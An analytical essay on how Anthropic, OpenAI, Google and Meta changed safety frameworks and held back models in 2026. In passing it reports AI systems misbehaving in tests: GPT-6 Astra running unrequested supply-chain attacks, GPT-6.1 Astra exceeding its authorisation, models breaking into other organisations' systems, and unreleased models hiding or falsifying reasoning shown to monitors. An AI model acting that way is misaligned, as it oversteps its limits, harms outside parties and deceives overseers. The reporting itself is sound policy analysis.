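Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first document of its kind from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A company that keeps such a commitment has to pause training or deployment whenever its safeguards are inadequate for its models' capabilities.

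Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy its Responsible Scaling Policy, and to some extent they did. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed three months later, and Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework. The dates alone are weak evidence of influence, but OpenAI acknowledged in footnotes to its 2025 version that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Rivals have therefore added to one another's safety rules as well as given one another reasons to relax them.

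On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its pledge with two lists. One contains measures it plans to take whatever others do, such as not weakening its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The other contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. The strongest apply only to "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or are part of a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they amount to this:

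| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
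| A competitor is close and careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply if even one close competitor is careless, which is the case that matters most in a race. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified in its policy that it may also pause in circumstances the promise does not cover, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

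OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, while Anthropic commits to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. Companies seldom know much about one another's unreleased models, so this difference in how they handle missing evidence could matter a great deal. For less advanced models, however, Anthropic's policy is stricter than OpenAI's, because its plan to maintain its existing weapons protections has no exception for careless competitors.

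Anthropic comes close, in its appendix, to publicly offering a deal in which everyone holds back together. A company under race pressure should welcome such a deal. But the offer commits Anthropic to little, because Anthropic decides for itself whether the others have done their part.

### What would a lone pause achieve?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite in a post published the same day. One was that its thresholds were ambiguous in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

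The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other developers to act. But the evidence was ambiguous, which made them harder to persuade, and the US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Finally, some safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND judged its highest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company with no rivals would face the same obstacle, but it could wait much longer for a solution.

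In the policy itself, Anthropic puts its argument about competition roughly as follows:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers.
2. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to influence the industry.
4. **Conclusion:** a lone pause could make the world less safe.

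Every developer can use a version of this argument. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 9.6%, or about 7.8% if one company stops. Each company can truthfully say that its withdrawal would reduce the total by less than two percentage points, but if all five continue for that reason, the full 9.6% remains.

Anthropic makes the bolder claim that withdrawing could *increase* the total risk. With these numbers, losing its research and influence would have to raise the risk at each of the other four companies from 2% to more than about 2.5%. One company's safety work might conceivably make that much difference, but the effect would be hard to measure, and a company is not the best judge of its own importance.

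The argument also assumes that rivals would continue at the same speed. Amodei concedes in his November 2026 essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leading company pulls its competitors along, they may slow down somewhat when it stops.

In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. In May 2025, it activated a demanding set of safeguards known as ASL-3, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, and it says it did so alone and at reasonable cost. This is evidence against the strong thesis, at least for safeguards of that difficulty, but Anthropic claims that the next ones will be much harder.

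### Most of the changes did not mention rivals

The competitor clauses attract the most attention, but both companies have changed their frameworks in many other ways. The table lists the more important changes and the reasons the companies gave.

| Date | Change | Effect | Stated reason | Rivals mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months of accumulated improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three | Looser | Frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones | No |
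| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Looser | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI removes persuasion from its framework | Looser | Persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework includes the competitor clause | Looser if used | A careless rival would limit what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve | Yes |
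| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser | The relevant dangers do not warrant it | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its pause pledge | Looser | A lone pause might backfire, and some safeguards need collective action | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic introduces regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Tighter | Transparency and accountability | No |
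| July 2026 | Anthropic guarantees fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Looser | Some of the information is highly sensitive | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened their rules several times without mentioning a competitor. Some of their explanations are persuasive. For example, a team that has to repeat a full assessment every few months may well have little time to improve its methods. Anthropic's change in May 2025 looks more convenient, because it narrowed the company's security standard in the same month that ASL-3 first took effect.

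A developer's stated reason can also omit competition when competition played a part. OpenAI said it relies more on automated testing because it can now develop and release better models more often. The technology does allow more frequent releases, but OpenAI doesn't have to make them, and rivals may be one reason it does.

It is also hard to judge whether the changes strengthen or weaken safety commitments overall, because a company can cover more dangers while promising less about each. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the 2025 version for its clearer structure and for covering the danger that a model might act against the company's wishes during internal use. But it also criticized OpenAI for not stating how confident it needed to be in its safeguards, so that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

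### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI's safety practices tightened faster than its published rules in 2026. In August, it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. It promised more monitoring, earlier safeguards during development and tougher requirements for the later stages of training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% in computing costs. That is a considerable expense for a company competing for chips, and OpenAI accepted it without any agreement that its rivals would do the same.

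OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical level, but OpenAI said it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached that level. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks on 1 September 2026, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version. It therefore had to work out the safeguards when it already had a Critical model.

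Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, this would be a full "safety case", the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. Its *Safety* page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at each stage, from isolated test environments during research to monitoring after release. These practices go well beyond the 2025 rules. It would be easier to hold OpenAI to them if it had added them to the framework,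 and easier still if it had also removed the competitor clause.

Developers also need staff to apply their frameworks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes an August report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

Some of OpenAI's obligations now come from law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document covers "harmful manipulation", which overlaps with the persuasion category OpenAI had chosen to remove from its own framework a year earlier, so the law restored at least part of what OpenAI had dropped.

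Anthropic's later revisions, from April to July 2026, were smaller, tightening some commitments and loosening others. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic also clarified what counts as a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, one of the two ways a model can qualify as highly capable. Progress would have to be twice as fast as expected without AI's help, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI's help only offset a slowdown from other causes.

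This definition may soon matter. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even a full doubling on that measure would not necessarily cross Anthropic's threshold, because overall progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic's earlier record. The appendix's promises to delay apply only once a model qualifies.

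Anthropic now also sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it calls nonbinding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met one goal almost three months early, even though there was no penalty for missing it. The company built an automated system to find ways around its weapons safeguards and compared the results with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the roadmap of 19 October adds a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

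Anthropic now discloses more about its risks than it did in 2023, but it promises less about when it will stop. OpenAI has become stricter since August 2026, mostly through practices it could abandon without breaking a published rule.

### Admissions of race pressure, or corrections?

The competitor clause in Anthropic's rewrite can partly be read as an open admission of race pressure, since the company wrote that a "collective action problem" had driven the change. But Anthropic was responding to pressure it expected in the future. The rewrite does not show that a rival had already made it weaken the safeguards on any particular model.

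A more favourable reading is that Anthropic was correcting a promise it should never have made in that form. It had promised to pause if its models reached certain thresholds before it had the required safeguards, but it had left most of those safeguards undefined and could not measure the thresholds reliably. Some of the safeguards may have been more than any single company could put in place. GovAI thinks, on balance, that being honest about such constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. It adds that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

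A developer can make a vague promise precise without making it depend on rivals, which weakens this defence. Anthropic says that it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It could also have kept the pledge and added an exception for cases where a competitor was confirmed to be careless, much as OpenAI did. Instead, it made its strongest promises conditional on evidence that competitors were behaving well or that there were none. This went further than was needed to fix a badly written rule, and the most natural explanation is fear of being overtaken.

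Support for binding rules makes Anthropic's position more coherent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models and letting the government block those that present unacceptable risks. Such a law would remove much of the reason for a competitor clause, because it would hold every company to the same minimum.

GovAI also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had not done so by late 2026, and its main changes strengthened its commitments. But OpenAI had to answer for the Hugging Face attack, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would have done if the attack hadn't happened.

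Nobody has shown that either company has used its competitor clause. OpenAI would have had to announce doing so, and its changes since August have added safeguards instead. It also appears to lack the knowledge to confirm that a particular rival is careless, as the clause requires. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cited its autumn pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

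Anthropic's rules would make a similar decision harder to make quietly. If the company justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risks other developers already pose, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also explain in the report how it compares with its competitors and how that comparison affected its assessment. OpenAI's advisory group can still consider other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient, and outsiders might never learn how much this affected its judgment.

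## Which finished models were held back, and why?

A company that promises to hold back gives up nothing until it has a finished model it could sell. If competition leaves developers no real choice, as the strong thesis holds, they should seldom leave such a model unsold for long. Each case of restraint therefore counts against that thesis, provided it was costly and voluntary. Shelving a weak model costs a company little, and holding a model back isn't voluntary when the company lacks the chips to run it or a government blocks its release.

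There are seven main cases, six of them from 2026:

| Model | How the developer held it back | Stated reason | What rivals were selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Summer 2022 to early 2023: no release | Fear of starting an arms race, and a wish for more safety work | No comparable public chatbot until ChatGPT in November 2022 |
| Claude Mythos | February to June 2026: no general release, but selected partners had access from April | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | GPT-5.5, from April |
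| GPT-6 Astra | August to September 2026: slower release, with the strongest cyber abilities reserved for selected testers | "Critical" cyber abilities | Claude Fable 5 |
| A Muse model from Meta | Delay disclosed in September 2026 | Safety and security | Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned October 2026 release shelved in September | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Claude Opus 5.5 |
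| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access from 30 September 2026 | Unclear | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Newer Anthropic models | Autumn 2026: no general release | Safeguards against misuse not good enough | GPT-6 Astra, several Gemini 4 models |

### Claude in 2022

Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a *TIME* profile, that Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company was a year old and had about 50 employees. The public had no comparable chatbot at the time, and Amodei knew that releasing Claude could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he kept it private and continued testing it.

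According to NDTV, Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had held Claude back because it worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He was therefore at least as concerned about how competitors would react to Claude's release as about what Claude itself might do.

*Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) reproduces a passage from *TIME* in which Amodei compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its model to a prisoner's dilemma, because the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have released the model. If Anthropic preferred to hold it back, it must have cared about something besides its market position.

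The evidence for Anthropic's motive in holding back its chatbot is Amodei's own account, given years later, when Anthropic was marketing itself as cautious. The rumours that reached OpenAI in November 2022 support the claim that Anthropic had a chatbot, but they don't show why it was kept private. Another possible reason is that a start-up of 50 people might have struggled to serve a popular product.

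Amodei called the decision to hold back Claude "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). That is easy to believe given ChatGPT's success, but even OpenAI had not foreseen it. Anthropic did not know how much it was giving up, so the decision is weaker evidence of its willingness to bear a loss than if it had known.

The delay did not prevent the race that Amodei feared, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Believers in the strong thesis can fairly cite this as a case where one developer's restraint achieved little. But the delay probably achieved something, since a launch that summer might have started the race several months earlier. Anthropic was also free to wait, even though it was small and young.

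### Was Mythos too dangerous to sell?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* lists eleven partners, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase and two of Anthropic's competitors, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to restrict access.

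Anthropic said it held Mythos back because the model was too good at breaking into computers. Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and web browsers, and anyone with access to it could have exploited such flaws before the software's developers fixed them.

In February 2019, OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to generate fake news. Some researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI published the full model that November, after the harms it feared had not appeared. The episode shows that a developer can sincerely overestimate a danger, and that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising whether or not the developer intends it to be.

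The evidence for Mythos was much better. In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz admitted that he was taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but argued that a false claim would soon have backfired, because Anthropic had demonstrated many of the flaws in public and the biggest technology and security companies had joined the programme. This is a persuasive argument that the flaws were real, since Apple and Microsoft make some of the affected software and can tell a real flaw from an invented one, though they are less able to judge how much damage a general release would have done.

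Anthropic made a version of the model generally available on 9 June as Claude Fable 5. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, written after the release, accepts that the cautious rollout may have been justified. It adds that people can get around a public model's safeguards, and that this apparently happened soon after the launch.

Amazon's chief executive reportedly warned the US government about that breach, and the White House responded with an export control order that shut the model down, according to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon reportedly led the White House to shut down*. Because the government forced this withdrawal, it isn't evidence that Anthropic was willing to forgo sales. But it supports the safety reason for the earlier delay, because it suggests the safeguards were still imperfect after four months of work.

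Other explanations for the delay are less convincing. Weak performance can't be the reason, since the Stratechery analyst found that Fable made GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb". A shortage of computing power is harder to exclude, because Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and larger models cost more to run. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) mentions such a shortage and a wish to slow spending as possible reasons why AI companies were holding models back that summer. But a company short of chips would ration use of any kind, whereas Anthropic restricted particular subjects. Fable passed conversations about bioweapons or cybersecurity to an older, less capable model, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*.

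Anthropic surely welcomed the publicity, though not all of it was good. Tech Trenches points out that an unauthorised group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, which was embarrassing for a company that had just called the model too dangerous for the public.

Fortune (2026) reports a less charitable explanation from David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who claims that Amodei's strategy is "regulatory capture", in which Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that suit it. That could explain why Anthropic talks so much about danger. It explains less well why the company went months without selling to the public, unless Anthropic expected the rules to be worth more than the sales.

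### What did four months cost?

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but waited until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards, to release one generally. That October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI criticised the company's response to the backlash over its leaked AI safety bill. Amodei replied on X with a list of nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", he wrote, as quoted in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

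For this to be right, Anthropic must have been several months ahead in February, and its rivals must have closed much of the gap by June. Outsiders disagree on how far ahead it was. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared Mythos with other companies' models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam found Claude models had gone from well behind OpenAI's to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but noted that the index had always tended to underrate Claude models, so a narrow lead on it may represent a larger one in practice.

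The Stratechery review suggests a larger lead. If Fable was clearly better than GPT-5.5 in June, then Anthropic still had some of its advantage after waiting four months, at least over the products that OpenAI had released. OpenAI began to show GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners that same month, so the advantage may not have lasted long. Anthropic itself said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Had Anthropic put Mythos on sale in February, it would have had about eight months before that near match. It got about four. (This compares only one ability, and one that Anthropic had restricted in Fable anyway.)

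Amodei's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured the loss. He wrote the post while defending himself against a critic, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large. But Anthropic was about to list its shares, and investors don't usually like to hear that a company gave away its lead. Four months is a long time by Amodei's own standard. In his November essay, he wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

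The disadvantages that continued after June are easier to confirm, because outsiders described them. Mint reports that Fable's restrictions angered developers and other users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* criticised the new data-retention rules and filters, and argued that a few misplaced elements can badly damage an otherwise comprehensive safety policy. By August, Mowshowitz was describing Fable's adoption as relatively low. Amodei said in his October post that rivals sometimes promote their own models by pointing to how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. If so, Anthropic kept a safeguard that put it at a competitive disadvantage.

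Still, caution is easier for a leader than for a company that is level with its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and the Mythos delay fits that prediction. If Anthropic was six months ahead and waited for four, it used only part of its lead and was never overtaken. The case counts against a strong thesis that covers every developer, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have waited if OpenAI had been ready to launch an equally good model in March.

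The delay may also have ended for more than one reason. At the start of June, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, just over a week before it launched Fable. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings and launches repeatedly fell close to financing events in 2026, but concedes that this does not prove anyone timed them. With so many launches and financial dates in one year, some were bound to coincide.

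### OpenAI's two Astra models

GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cyberattacks, so OpenAI slowed its release and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber abilities. The version for everyone else refuses advanced cyber requests.

AISI's pre-release tests of Astra provide outside evidence of the danger. The tests took place in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against targets outside its assignment, without being asked to. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

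The restriction probably did little harm to OpenAI's business. OpenAI began releasing Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it, and most customers have no use for the abilities that it withheld. OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack in July. Two months after that attack, even a company that cared only about profit would have had good reason not to sell a model that was better at hacking.

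GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case. OpenAI planned to release it in October but shelved the release on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

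OpenAI had no comfortable lead at that point. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier, and OpenAI had unveiled GPT-6 Sol within minutes of it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the industry's safety announcements. Rivals kept releasing models afterwards. Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In early November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model that came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of ability. Shelving a flagship amid such competition is hard to reconcile with the strong thesis.

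Safety may not have been OpenAI's only reason for this decision. The company was still dealing with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack, and another break-in by one of its models could have led to lawsuits and new regulation. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a defective product, since a business that uses one to tidy its database does not want it looking through payroll records. OpenAI would therefore have had reason to make the same decision as ordinary quality control, and may have acted partly to protect its sales.

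Outside reporting makes it unlikely that OpenAI and Anthropic were using safety to hide disappointing models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. Some of these models were hard to contain even in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them.

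These sources are anonymous, but they were hardly promoting their employers. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and employees feared the companies would put profits ahead of safety. There is also public evidence of the models' abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

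### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with restricted initial access, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. Google could have been guarding against misuse, as Anthropic and OpenAI said they were, but companies also start with a few users to find faults or because they can't yet serve everyone. More Gemini 4 models followed in quick succession, which suggests that any caution about the series as a whole did not last long.

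Google also shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it remains unclear whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons. Siegler, writing in August, thought that Google had fallen behind again and suggested internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI as causes. None of these has to do with safety, though Siegler was explaining Google's general position, not this decision. The case is mainly a warning against counting every cancelled model as restraint, because companies often drop weak or late products, and one that does so in a year of AI break-ins will be tempted to cite safety.

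In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On 5 August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a set-up mistake by the outside firm that ran the test. The break-in gives some independent reason to think that Meta had a problem to deal with, but doesn't establish that it caused the delay.

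Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that the industry did not need a joint slowdown. If he is right, companies can already slow down on their own, contrary to the strong thesis. But he opposes outside limits, so he has an obvious interest in presenting his company as able to restrain itself. It is hard to give his example much weight without knowing how long the delay lasted or what the company lost by waiting.

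### Anthropic's autumn hold

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was also holding back newer models. News reports differed on the extent. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company had delayed releasing only "some" frontier models, until it could better detect and prevent misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* also referred to some postponed launches.

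The narrower description fits Anthropic's behaviour better. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slower pace. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it limited Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic product manager Dianne Penn told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Her distinction is reasonable, but customers saw no gap in the supply of new Claude models.

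Anthropic's stated reason is believable, given what happened to Fable's safeguards in June and what Mills's sources said in November. Legal risk may also have contributed to the decision. Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests, and a newly listed company has more to fear from a lawsuit over another such incident.

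Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but this cost is the hardest to check. Outsiders can date the Mythos delay, at least from April onwards. To assess the autumn hold, they would need to know which models Anthropic had ready, when it had meant to sell them and how much better they were than Fable 5.2. Tech Trenches observes that the products that bring in money this quarter arrived on schedule.

Investors did not treat the essay as bad news. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day, to $106.45. Some of that rise came from index funds, which had to buy the shares because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading. If investors were forcing developers to hurry, one would expect them to penalize a company for admitting to a delay. The share price shows no sign of that, though it can't show that restraint is profitable.

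### Withheld from customers, used by engineers

Anthropic kept using its most capable models internally while the public had no access to them. Its August risk report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. The company said it had no plans to release Model 2.

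Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 may not have been restraint. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 might instead be too specialised for general use or too dangerous, or that Anthropic might worry that it would speed up other developers. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

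When a developer withholds a model out of worry that it would speed up others' AI work, it is harder to tell whether the motive is safety or competition. A developer that keeps a good research assistant to itself loses sales, but its own engineers can still use it and its rivals' engineers can't. Anthropic released Fable with restrictions that made it less useful for advanced AI development. Its stated aim was to avoid helping people build AI tools without similar safeguards, but the restrictions also put competitors at a disadvantage.

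Internal use could be very valuable. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the company's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Even at the bottom of that range, Anthropic would do in four months what used to take more than five. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's AI use, including models it also sells, so it does not measure what a withheld model adds. But it suggests that a company can give up months of sales without falling far behind in research.

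Some of Mills's sources expect more of this and described a debate over whether the companies should stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face attack supports that claim, since it involved unreleased models. If a developer stopped using a powerful model internally, that would be more convincing evidence of restraint. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research is a small step in that direction.

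## What do open-weight releases show?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or find out who is using the copies. By contrast, it can later release a model it has held back, and it can switch off a model it sells access to if something goes wrong.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most safeguards. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it cannot do this for people who download the model and run it themselves. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse some requests, which a skilled user can undo with further training. The developer also earns little directly, because other companies can host the model and collect the fees.

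Releasing open weights gives a company's work to its rivals for free, but this makes more sense for a company that is behind in the race. Few customers would have paid for its model anyway, and a good free model limits what the leaders can charge. Outside developers who adopt the model also write tools and find improvements that the company can use. Race pressure can therefore push a trailing company towards open release, which is the hardest kind to undo.

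### Meta's changes of course

Meta has changed its policy on weights several times since 2023:

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | LLaMA | Approved researchers, until a leak |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Anyone, with commercial use allowed |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Anyone |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Anyone |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Nobody outside Meta |
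| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Anyone |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Anyone, with some commercial limits |

The first change was partly an accident. According to a blog post by the software vendor Miraflow, LLaMA's weights leaked online within weeks of release, and Meta embraced the developers who had started building on them. Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission. These terms suited a company that wanted small developers to adopt its model but didn't want to help its largest competitors.

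*Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) presented Llama 3.1 405B as the first open model at the frontier. Zuckerberg wrote that openness would give more people access to AI and keep power from concentrating in a few companies (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He also gave commercial reasons: Meta's business did not depend on selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little revenue, and it did not want to depend on a rival's AI the way its apps depended on Apple's phones. He expected the field to stay so competitive that giving away any one model would not give up much of a lead. He argued that open models would be safer too, but the commercial reasons would have been enough without that claim.

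After DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025, Meta assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek had built it, and one of Meta's directors told colleagues that DeepSeek's model might outperform even the next Llama, according to reports summarised by Fortune (2025). A CNBC report quoted by Siegler traced Llama 4's troubles to R1, which it said led Meta to reconsider the design of its own model. Some at Meta were also upset that R1 incorporated parts of Llama's architecture, which Meta had shared openly, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2025).

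### Why did Meta close Muse Spark?

Meta had a serious safety reason for keeping Muse Spark's weights private. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model as likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta lowered the risk by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, detecting and deterring persistent misuse, and monitoring long-term behaviour for signs of a threat. Detection and monitoring work only while Meta controls access, so publishing the weights would have removed those safeguards. According to Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*, Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, later told Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas" early in training, especially in biology.

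However, some of Meta's own results suggest that publishing Muse Spark would have added less danger than the rating implies, because attackers could already download a model about as useful. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on tests of the main obstacles to a chemical or biological attack. One open model scored 56.3 in biology, against 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 for operational execution. Muse Spark beat that model only in chemistry, by 66.7 to 53.3.

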